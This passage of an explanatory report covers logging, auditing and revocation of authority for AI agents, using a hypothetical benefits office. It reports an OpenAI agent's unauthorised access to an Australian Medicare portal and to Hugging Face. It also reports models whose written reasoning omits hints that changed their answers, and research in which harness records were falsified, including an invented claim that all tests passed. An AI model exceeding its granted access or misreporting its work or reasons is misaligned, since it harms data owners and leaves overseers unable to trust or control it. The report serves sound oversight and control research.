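The second premise, that the office never invents an entry, favors the office. This strengthens the main conclusion, because even such an office cannot prove from its own log that the log is complete. But the result about disproof depends on this premise. If the office could invent entries, a logged hold without an approval might never have taken place.

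The third premise is the hardest to meet in practice, because few offices have an outside recorder that sees everything and makes no mistakes. Zhao calls an independent record necessary but not sufficient, since an agent that can get around the gateway leaves no trace in either log. The proof also covers only certainty and leaves out sampling and materiality, which auditors normally use to decide how much doubt they can accept.

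Zhao wants the organisation to specify four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A vague claim such as "We log everything" fails at this stage because it specifies none of them.

### Sixty missing letters

Suppose the benefits office sent 10,000 decision letters last month but logged only 9,940. The log's hash chain still verifies from the first entry to the last, and the root matches the audit office's copy. These checks can't reveal the 60 missing letters because the hashes cover only the letters that were logged. An auditor could find the gap by comparing the log with the records of the firm that prints and posts the letters, which charges by the item and recorded 10,000.

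The difference between the totals can understate how many letters are missing from the log. If the log also contained ten entries for letters that the firm never posted, it would be missing 70 letters, but the totals would still differ by 60. The office therefore has to match posted letters to log entries by claim number and look for unmatched items in both sets.

The direction of the check also matters when an auditor takes a sample. If she draws entries from the log and looks for the corresponding letters, she will never find an omission, however many she draws. If she draws 100 letters from the printing firm's records and looks for them in the log, she has about a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 60. With 500 letters, her chance is about 95 per cent. Financial auditors test for completeness the same way, by tracing from outside documents into the books.

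Numbering the entries would help detect missing ones only if something other than the logging software assigned the numbers. If the software numbers each entry as it writes the log, the numbers run from 1 to 9,940 without a gap, even if some decisions were never logged.

The count shows that the two records disagree, but not why. Zhao gives a hypothetical case in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account while the agent's signed log has three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Similarly, a clerk may have typed the 60 letters by hand while the case system was down. If the office also sends decisions through a website, those never reach the printing firm, so the firm's records cannot reveal gaps in that part of the log.

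### The experiment with 28 false records

Zhao supports the proof with an experiment from *Hearsay*, a preprint on coding agents. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and also writes the record of the run. They added a hash chain to the record kept by a harness called aider, then made the harness falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph that the model had never produced, which stated that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

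They also kept a ledger, outside the harness, of every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program compared this ledger with the record and found all 28 falsehoods. It classed anything missing from the record as an omission, and anything in the record but not in the ledger as a fabrication or a rewrite.

The hash chain's score was a foregone conclusion. The harness computed the chain over whatever it wrote, so the chain could not have failed, and the 28 runs demonstrate the point rather than measure anything. The ledger's perfect score also came from an easy test on one simple harness, with falsehoods that the researchers had planted and knew about. Their later tests are more informative:

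| Test | False records found | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen records in five formats, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 under exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 under the final list |
| New runs with another company's model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | None of 84 |
| Forgeries by a model that knew the rules, original check | 65 of 100 | None of 21 in one format |
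| Second half of those forgeries, repaired check | 50 of 50 | 2 of 21 in the same format |

The exemptions cover text that a harness may legitimately write itself. For the first test, Dai and colleagues wrote part of the exemption list after reading the records, so the single false alarm makes the method look better than it is. The second test avoids that problem. In all 35 of its successes, the forging model copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and the original check accepted the sentence because it was in the ledger.

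Careful reading detected alterations less reliably than the ledger did. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and gave them to three AI models and 20 people. One model noticed 49 per cent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the clean records. Another noticed 85 per cent but also suspected 42 per cent of the clean records. The people, by majority vote, noticed 37 per cent and suspected 10 per cent. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When two of the models judged whether aider's records were faithful, neither could tell records with a missing reply from faithful ones.

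Records also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model again, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of its 28 records in one set of runs lacked calls that the model had made. Across 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. However, a language model made those judgments, and the human spot check did not cover them.

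The outside ledger also has gaps. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues set the harness to change any failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The log of model traffic then contained the same false result as the record. The environment log still exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it had recorded the test program's own failure code. But the last output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger holds its success or failure code but not its content. The method also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. To check this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. They tested only five harnesses on fourteen short programming tasks, which are very different from the work of a benefits office.

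A benefits office may find it easier than a software company does to get a second record, because the bank that makes its payments already keeps one and has no reason to hide a hold. If the bank's record shows no payment on an open claim, the office's log should contain a hold or some other reason. Any missing payment without a logged reason deserves an inquiry.

### Whether the recorded reasons are the real ones

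A complete log may still record the wrong reasons for a decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the reasoning justified the answer on other grounds. Both models are well out of date, and newer ones may do better.

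More recent models still misdescribe what supports their answers. The three models that read records for Dai and colleagues had to quote a passage for each conclusion and label the passage's source. A mechanical rule then checked the labels, counting a passage as corroborated if it was anything other than the agent's own words.

| Model | Quotations it called corroborated | Quotations the rule found corroborated | Passages not in the material |
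|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 87% | 69% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 96% | 41% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 94% | 48% | 15% |

Five people who labelled a sample of 100 quotations agreed with the rule on 82, which leaves too few errors to explain the two larger gaps. The test covers only what a model cites as evidence, but for the office it may be more useful than a test of the model's reasoning as a whole. If the supplier's system writes "unexplained deposit, no supporting document", the office should check whether the file lacks a document before it stores that sentence as the reason for a hold.

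The officer's stated reason deserves the same suspicion. In the sample entry she wrote "unexplained deposit", and the main factor on her screen was a deposit of €1,900. Those two words do not show whether she weighed the deposit or paraphrased the screen. If the same words appeared beside 480 of the month's 500 holds, they would be boilerplate, but the log would look just as complete.

Evidence about the reasons people record is less systematic. Police officers give a reason when they search Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that some logged reasons were as vague as "investigation". Zhao describes a logical limit on what records can prove. In the invented email case, the agent sends a document to a press address after somebody clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The log proves that the window registered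 a click under that person's account. But a separate server that issues permissions has no record of one for that recipient and attachment, so the click does not prove that the person approved that email. Even a valid permission would not prove what the approver understood.

The office would learn more by asking for a fact that is in the file but not shown beside the score, such as the date on a payslip, than by lengthening the form's text box, which would probably produce longer boilerplate. An officer could not supply the date without opening the file, but she could still copy it and defer to the score.

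### Who may read the record, and in time for what

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that one trace rarely serves everyone. A developer wants every step and error, an auditor wants the policy versions and permissions, and a person on the receiving end may need only the action that concerned them, the organisation responsible and a way to have it corrected. Each of them also needs it by a different time. In the benefits office it might look like this:

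| Reader | What they need | Useful until |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | The claimant's file and the basis of the score | She places the hold |
| Claimant | Notice of the hold, the reason, someone to contact | The rent is due |
| Claimant's lawyer | The full entry and proof that nobody changed it | The appeal closes |
| Head of the fraud team | Overrides and errors across all holds | The next batch of scores arrives |
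| Outside auditor | The log, the policy in force and an independent record | The office deletes the logs |

Legal rights of access help the lawyer more than the claimant, because the answer can come too late for the claimant. Under the GDPR, an organisation has one month to answer a person's request for their data, or three if the request is complex. A claimant who asks on 12 March, the day of the hold, may not get an answer until 12 April, after the April rent was due.

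The EU Court of Justice considered what that answer must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient. The customer asked how the agency had reached that result. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

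The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to get that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the outcome. For claim 4412, the office might explain that the score would have been 62 without the February deposit, but it could only do so honestly if it had kept the input and the model version.

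The agency had invoked trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company which believes an explanation would reveal a protected secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a trade secret is no longer enough to defeat a request. But the claimant's lawyer might never see the document and have to rely on a judge's reading of it.

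The right is a limited means of control because it applies only to solely automated decisions, and the benefits office could argue that its officer's involvement exempts the holds. The right is also slow to enforce. An Austrian court found in the customer's favour in 2019, but the Luxembourg judgment on what the agency still had to disclose came more than five years later.

Public documents about software agents describe records far more clearly than remedies. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public artifacts to see whether a reader could tell how each control worked. Of these, 46 were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

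| Control | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| A way to contest the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 | 0 |

The only clear route for contesting an action came from a general paper on design rather than a description of a working agent. Many artifacts mentioned review or rollback without explaining when review took place or which effects someone could undo. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because a second attempt does not take back an email the agent has already sent.

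These counts measure what authors chose to publish. A company may have an appeals desk that its engineers never mention, and a research paper about tool use has little reason to describe one. The pattern was similar among the 17 non-research artifacts, where nine had clear traces and one had a clear way to contest, but that is a small group. Shi and DiFranzo selected the artifacts for their detail, and a single person did the coding. The audit therefore cannot show how many deployed agents lack a remedy, but it does show that a buyer who reads the public documents will usually learn how to watch an agent and seldom how to reverse what it did.

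### The Post Office's Horizon system

The UK Post Office's Horizon system shows what can happen when only one side controls the records. Horizon was an accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu and introduced from 1999, that did not use AI. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much money the branch should have. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

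English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. A sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall recorded by Horizon therefore needed information about the system's faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls.

The court also found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the older version of Horizon, such a transaction could look as if it came from the branch. Until 2015, the logs for Fujitsu's most powerful user accounts recorded when someone logged on and off, but not what they did in between.

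A hash chain would have done little to help the sub-postmasters. If a bug produces a false shortfall before the software writes the entry, the chain protects the false entry, just as aider's chain protected the invented paragraph. A full log of remote sessions, kept by someone other than Fujitsu, would have been more useful. It could have shown a defendant whether anyone had accessed the accounts on the day in question, and it would have helped the Post Office in cases where nobody had.

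In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and strongly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024, about twenty years after some of the convictions.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the experimental agent internally, without the full safeguards of its public products, and had given it a research question about spending on medicines. The agent obtained files that were not public. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

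Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. In Australian time, the delays were as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
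| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have the news | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Some reports put the access on 18 June, the date in the United States, and so count 84 days to OpenAI's email.

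OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct the event but did not find the relevant part for almost eight weeks. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the company discovered the incident only when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation work, after its agents had broken into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of runs. A log that large cannot protect anyone outside the company unless software searches it while the agent is working or soon afterwards.

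The portal was a possible second source, since a website can keep its own record of visits, but it raised no alarm that anyone acted on. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the access. An independent record serves the purpose Zhao gives it only if someone compares it with the other record. OpenAI did not know there was anything to compare until August, and the portal's operator did not know until September.

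OpenAI took another 29 days to pass on what it had found. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent an early warning and noted that the details were provisional. The email then went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours. After that, the agency's own checks and internal reporting took most of the nine days before the prime minister's office heard.

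The first notice also turned out to be incomplete. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (the passwords or keys that open a system). According to IT-Online, OpenAI's public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. But until Services Australia had done its own investigation, it had to plan its response around an account from the company whose agent had caused the problem. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the access and the company's handling of the response.

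Government bodies are also slow to report their own failures. Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026) describes an analysis by the security firm Adaca, which found that Australian public bodies took an average of 108 days to notify the privacy regulator of a breach, while companies in 11 other industries took three days. These figures are only loosely comparable with the OpenAI case because they come from a different reporting scheme and cover many kinds of breach.

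At the time, AI companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report on the aftermath. The Australian government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that how long companies will have is still unclear. The starting point will also matter a good deal, because a deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's finding and its email, but not the 54 days before anyone at the company noticed the incident.

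## Giving software authority that can be withdrawn

Services Australia had never given the OpenAI agent any authority, so it had none to withdraw. By contrast, an organisation that deploys an agent decides what the agent may do and can later withdraw that permission. How soon the withdrawal takes effect depends on how the software holds the authority, how far the agent has passed it on and what the agent has already started.

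Suppose the benefits office uses an agent to deal with incomplete claims. The agent emails claimants about missing documents, deletes duplicate uploads and releases payments of up to €500 once a file is complete.

### The parts of a delegation

Before the agent starts, the office has to settle five things:

- who grants the authority: the head of claims;
- who receives it: the claims agent, under an identity of its own;
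- which actions it covers: those three, on incomplete claims only;
- when it ends: at 5 pm on Friday;
- whether the agent may pass it on: yes, but never more than it holds itself.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, borrow this structure from contract law. They also let the person granting authority attach conditions, such as allowing an agent to read a mailbox only from inside the company's network. Security engineers use the term "attenuation" for the narrowing of authority at each handover.

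The head of claims could have given the agent her password instead. The agent could then do everything she can, and the audit trail would record its actions as hers. To stop it, she would have to change the password, which would also lock out any other program that used it. If she transferred her account to the agent, the account would no longer be hers.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) is about shoppers and social media users who let an agent operate their accounts, but its definition of delegation also fits office work. Zhang and Xu describe the authority to use such an agent as revocable, identity-preserving, scope-limited and mode-specific. "Identity-preserving" means the user remains the account holder and the agent acts as her representative. "Mode-specific" means the delegation changes how she uses her rights but adds no new ones. They also distinguish delegation from ordinary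 programming access, which a platform gives developers on its own terms.

An agent may be able to do things it has no authority to do. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a pre-draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, warn that without explicit controls a system will act to the limits of its ability. If a €500 payment limit appears only in the agent's written instructions, the payment system will still accept a request for €5,000. The limit has to be in the payment system or in something the payment system checks.

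### How an access token carries authority

That something is usually an access token, a short piece of data that the agent presents with each request. OAuth, the most widely used standard for this, lets an application act for a person without learning her password. In the benefits office it could work like this:

1. The head of claims signs in to the office's authorisation server and approves the grant.
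2. The server issues a token containing the agent's identifier, the permitted actions and an expiry time, and adds its digital signature.
3. The agent attaches the token to a request, such as "release €310 on claim 2087".
4. The payment system checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token covers the action. It then makes the payment or refuses.

The payment system can do all this without contacting the authorisation server, which makes the check fast but withdrawal difficult. As Ibrahim and Li point out, a token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it. If the head of claims withdraws the grant at 10:01, a token issued at 10:00 still has a valid signature and a future expiry time, so the payment system accepts it.

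The usual remedy is to make each token expire long before the grant does. The grant runs until Friday, but each token lasts an hour or a few minutes, and the agent keeps fetching new ones. After a withdrawal, the server refuses to issue the next token.

### Expiry, revocation lists and live checks

An agent that acts 20 times a minute can take up to 1,200 more actions after the office withdraws its authority, if the withdrawal takes effect only when a 60-minute token expires. With a 5-minute token, it can take up to 100. If every action were a €500 payment, the office could lose €600,000 in the first case and €50,000 in the second. These worst cases occur when the withdrawal comes just after a renewal. For withdrawals at random moments, the averages would be half as large.

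The calculation follows a formula that Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest for budgeting leftover authority:

further actions = actions per minute × (token lifetime + delay before the withdrawal arrives)

A one-minute delay adds 20 actions in both cases, which is less than 2% of 1,200 but 20% of 100. An office that shortens the lifetime of its tokens therefore also has to speed up its announcements.

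Tokens expire without any message to the payment system. The office could also send the payment system a revocation list, a regularly updated file of tokens to refuse, or have it check with the authorisation server before each action that the grant is still valid. The figures below are for one agent taking 20 actions a minute and exclude transmission delays.

| Method | Further actions after withdrawal | Cost |
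|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | Up to 1,200 | One renewal an hour |
| 5-minute token | Up to 100 | 12 renewals an hour; a short server failure stops the agent |
| Revocation list, updated every minute | Up to 20 | 60 downloads an hour for each service that accepts tokens |
| Live check | Only actions that have already passed the check | 1,200 checks an hour; every action waits for a reply |

Shorter token lifetimes and live checks make the office more dependent on its authorisation server. If the server fails for ten minutes, about one in six agents with 60-minute tokens will have to stop because they can't renew them. All agents with 5-minute tokens will stop during the failure, and agents subject to live checks will stop at once.

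Bucci and Lu want a system to refuse any action it cannot verify, even during a network failure. In the payment system, this is clearly right for an agent that places holds, because claimants keep receiving their money when a hold is refused. But when an agent releases payments, refusal leaves honest families unpaid, so the office also needs officers who can release payments by hand.

Even with a live check, somebody may withdraw the grant in the moment between the server confirming it and the payment going through. Bucci and Lu call this race unavoidable, and ask organisations to decide beforehand whether an action in progress may finish and how to record it.

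The office can use different methods depending on what is at stake. A 60-minute token may be enough for reading files, while payments justify a live check. The office could also cap the agent's spending at €5,000 a day, which would limit the loss even if the withdrawal took effect slowly.

### One grant and its sub-agents

Agents often divide a task among other agents. The claims agent might pass on its authority like this:

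```
Head of claims
└── Claims agent: emails, deletions, payments up to €500, until Friday
    ├── Letter agent: emails on 40 named claims, until 5 pm today
    ├── Payment agent: payments on the same 40 claims, until 5 pm today
    │   └── Bank's agent: those 40 payments, for ten minutes
    └── Translation agent: texts for the same claims, until 5 pm today
```

Each handover narrows the authority, but the bank's agent is now three handovers away from the person who approved the work. It needs a way to check whether a payment request traces back to her approval.

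#### Tracing an action to the human grant

*HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance; Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a token for this purpose. The token holds a record, signed by the issuer, of who approved the task, what that person wanted done, the session and an expiry time. Each agent that passes the task on adds an entry with its identifier, the time and a summary of the action. The signature on each entry covers all earlier entries, linking them as in a hash chain.

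The bank's agent can check the whole token offline, using the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock. Dalugoda estimates that checking a chain of ten handovers takes less than 2 milliseconds. Under RFC 8693, the existing standard for exchanging OAuth tokens, the payment agent would have to obtain a new token from the authorisation server for the handover to the bank. The handover would fail if the server were down, but the server could refuse to issue the token after a withdrawal.

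HDP lacks that opportunity because it has no registry of revoked tokens. It relies on tokens expiring, by default after 24 hours. An agent taking 20 actions a minute could take up to 28,800 more in that time. Dalugoda recommends token lifetimes of minutes for sensitive uses. A rival proposal, the Intent Provenance Protocol, requires agents to consult a central revocation registry before every action, which has the drawbacks of any live check.

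HDP version 0.1 signs every entry with the issuer's key, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded a handover but does not prove that a particular agent made it. The token records the limits of the grant but does not enforce them. As with any log, only an independent record such as the bank's would reveal a payment that an agent left out. Dalugoda's company, Helixar, develops the protocol, and his paper analyses its security but does not report a field trial.

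#### Cascading revocation

When the head of claims withdraws the claims agent's grant, the agent's sub-agents should also lose the authority that came from it, which is called cascading revocation. The simplest method cuts off every agent below the withdrawn grant in the delegation tree. This works as long as each agent has received authority from only one source.

But if the appeals team also used the translation agent under its own grant, the simple cascade would cut off that agent and halt the appeals team's work too. If the cascade covered only the office's own systems, it would miss the bank's agent, which could go on submitting payments.

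Liu and colleagues define the correct result by comparing two sets:

agents that lose authority = agents reachable before the withdrawal − agents reachable after it

An agent is reachable if an unbroken chain of valid grants leads to it from a trusted starting point, here the head of claims or the head of appeals. Before the withdrawal, the claims, letter, payment, bank, translation and appeals agents are all reachable. Afterwards, only the appeals and translation agents are reachable, so the other four lose their authority.

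Liu and colleagues compared the methods by running workflows in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant.

| Method | Withdrawals with exactly the right result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off everyone below the grant | 35.7% | Cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another valid grant |
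| Cut off only agents in the same organisation | 49.0% | Missed an agent in all 880 cases that crossed an organisational boundary |
| Compare the sets before and after | 100% | None |

The comparison of sets scored perfectly by definition, because it was also the standard of correctness. The 320 cases are probably only 16 different ones, each run 20 times. The experiment shows that the two simpler methods fail whenever workflows have these shapes, but not how often real workflows have them. Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 public applications, and 31 of the graphs contained a component with more than one parent. These graphs show which component runs after which, so they are only indirect evidence about authority.

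Simultaneous withdrawals cause a subtler mistake. Suppose the claims agent and the appeals agent both withdraw their grants to the translation agent at noon, and the software handles each request separately. Each calculation still counts the other grant, so the translation agent keeps its authority with no valid grant. In randomly generated networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases. The software has to remove both grants before working out which agents are still reachable through the remaining grants.

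The method also assumes that one valid grant is enough. If the translation agent needed permission from both teams, losing either permission should stop it.

### Work already in the queue

Even with the right list of agents, withdrawing their authority may not stop work they have already handed over. Suppose the payment agent sends the bank 40 payments at 10:00, for processing at 14:00. The head of claims withdraws the grant at 11:00, and every token expires by noon. The bank still makes all 40 payments at 14:00, because it has already accepted them and does not check the tokens again.

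*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes similar leftovers in other workflows. A message may stay in a queue after somebody withdraws approval for it, a sub-agent may continue after its parent has changed the plan, and a stored result may remain after access to its source ends.

#### Measured failures to stop

Stopping the agent's program does not reliably stop the work either. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Khan built very small workflows without a language model, cancelled them while a tool was running and recorded when the tool's effect took place. A framework failed if the effect came after the framework had reported the cancellation.

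All six frameworks failed in at least one configuration. The five Python frameworks failed when the tool ran on a separate thread, a part of the program that can continue after the main task stops. In three of the Python frameworks, Khan also tested tools that the framework could interrupt, and these stopped cleanly. An operator who presses "cancel" is unlikely to know which kind of tool is running.

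Time limits gave mixed results. In some frameworks, an action took effect after the software had reported a timeout. The Agents SDK did not allow its own time limit to be set on a tool it could not interrupt, which seems the least misleading behaviour. Khan also found gaps in approval steps for individual actions, which the later discussion of reviewers covers.

These tests show that the failures can happen in software that people use, but not how often they happen. Khan collected 13 public incident reports, some of which describe cancellation failures, and treats that count as a minimum. He may have an interest in the results because he offers a product that closes the gaps, but anyone can rerun his tests. The tests concern the cancellation of running tasks, so they do not show how long a revoked token keeps working in a real organisation.

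#### Blocking the effect itself

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a preprint from September, ask what an organisation would need to know before it could say that a withdrawn grant can have no further effect. They find the usual signals insufficient. Applied to the benefits office, their analysis looks like this:

| Signal | What it establishes | What may still happen |
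|---|---|---|
| The agent confirms the cancellation | Its software has accepted or attempted the request | Sub-agents keep working; queued payments go ahead |
| The agent's program has ended | One program has stopped | Timers, other agents and the bank carry on |
| The server has revoked the token | The server no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it and instructions already accepted remain valid |

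Their solution adds a block at each point where an action takes effect, such as the bank's payment system. In simplified form, every grant has a version number. When the head of claims withdraws version 7, the authorisation server stops issuing authority under it. That step alone does not affect a payment already on its way, so each payment system then refuses every request that depends on version 7.

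Some payments may go through after the authority is withdrawn but before the bank's block is in place. Zhu and Wang do not treat these as cancelled. The bank has to issue a receipt for each one so that the office knows which payments went ahead.

They tested the design on one computer. A worker program scheduled an action, a harmless entry standing in for something like a payment. The controlling program then sent a cancellation and waited for the worker to confirm it. The worker then tried to carry out the action.

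| What the controlling program did | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the task and withdrew the grant | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, withdrew the grant and added the block | 2 | Rejected in both |

The block also held in one run after a restart, and in another against a program that had loaded its data before the withdrawal. All 17 cases in the suite ended as Zhu and Wang had specified beforehand. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

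The worker scheduled the action before any of the interventions, so the comparison shows that the block caused the rejection. But there were few runs, and the test involved no real bank, mail server or agent platform. The general guarantee comes from a mathematical proof, which assumes that the organisation has listed every route by which an action could take effect; any route missing from the list would remain open.

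Zhu and Wang's system gives one of three answers after a grant is withdrawn: the grant can have no further effect, it can still have an effect, or it is unknown whether it can. If the bank offers neither a block nor a way to look up pending payments, the third answer is the only accurate one, however long the office waits. The office would do better to check what the bank offers before signing the contract than to find out when it needs to stop the agent.

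The translation agent may keep working under the appeals team's grant, which still stands, but it should not use that grant to finish the claims team's texts. Zhu and Wang require a new authorisation decision for each piece of work that moves from one grant to another. Otherwise, any agent that somebody else also uses could keep acting on a withdrawn grant.

With HDP, the bank could later show that the 40 queued payments traced back to the head of claims, but it could not learn from HDP that she had since withdrawn the grant. With Zhu and Wang's design, the bank would refuse to process any of the payments whose final decision came after the block was in place. HDP needs much less cooperation between organisations, so it may be easier to adopt.

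### Four meanings of "revoked"

A supplier who reports that it has revoked an agent's access could mean that the agent can take no new actions, that nothing pending will go ahead, that nobody keeps the data it copied, or that somebody has undone what it did. The office's three kinds of action show how far apart these are:

| Meaning | A €310 payment | An email to a claimant | A deleted upload |
|---|---|---|---|
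| No new actions | The agent cannot release another payment | The agent cannot send another email | The agent cannot delete another file |
| Pending actions cancelled | The bank removes the payment from its 14:00 run | The mail server discards a message it has not yet sent | The storage system cancels a scheduled deletion |
| Copied data returned or deleted | The supplier erases its copy of the bank details | The supplier erases drafts and addresses; the claimant keeps the email | The supplier returns any copy before erasing it |
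| Completed effects reversed | The office has to recover the money | Nobody can unsend the email; the office can send a correction | The office restores the file if a copy exists |

Revoking a token achieves only the first, and only after the delays described above. Cancelling pending actions requires either a block or the cooperation of whoever holds the queue.

Revoking a token does not retrieve data that the supplier has already copied. The office has to rely on the supplier's promise to delete the data and whatever evidence of deletion it can give. Removing data from trained models and ending the contract raise further problems, which are part of withdrawing data and services. The order of the steps also matters in the case of the deleted upload. If the agent deleted the wrong file, the supplier's copy may be the only one left, and erasing it promptly would destroy it.

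Reversing a completed action is a new action and needs its own authority. Zhu and Wang therefore treat compensation for completed effects as a separate process. After the head of claims revokes the claims agent's grant, the agent cannot recover payments it made by mistake, so an officer or another agent with a new grant has to do it. If a claimant has already spent a mistaken payment on rent, it may be impossible to recover the money without causing new harm.

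The clause "We may end the supplier's access at any time" does not specify which of the four the office will get, or how soon. The office could find out by running a drill in which it queues a small test payment, withdraws the grant and watches the bank account as well as the agent's status page.

### What standards cover

Standards bodies have agreed on how to grant access and how to revoke a single token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, covers OAuth token revocation in RFC 7009 and token exchange in RFC 8693. RFC 7009 governs what happens at the issuing server, so a service that checks tokens without contacting that server can still accept a revoked token until it expires.

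Two newer protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which builds on OAuth and connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents from different suppliers. According to Zhou and Zhang's survey of November 2026, both standardise how the two ends identify themselves and set broad limits on access, but not how they limit particular operations. Both protocols let one party ask another to cancel a task, but Zhu and Wang stress that neither treats the reply as proof that the work has stopped.

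Proposals for longer chains of delegation are less settled. In March 2026 HDP was an individual submission to the IETF, which any author can make and which does not imply the organisation's approval. Another draft, the Agent Passport System, gives every agent a single parent, so it cannot represent the translation agent's two grants. Bucci and Lu's report, still a pre-draft, sets out sound requirements, such as checking authority when an action takes place, but does not prescribe a protocol for meeting them.

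How to identify an agent is also unsettled. The World Wide Web Consortium has standardised decentralised identifiers, which let the holder of a secret key prove control of an identifier without a central registry. SPIFFE, an industry standard, identifies the programs that run in a data centre. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that neither is enough for agents, because neither shows which model is running. If the supplier replaced the model behind the claims agent on Wednesday, the token from the head of claims would still work, although she had approved a different system. Ramil and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model and to its measured behaviour, but a routine update could then require a new grant of authority.

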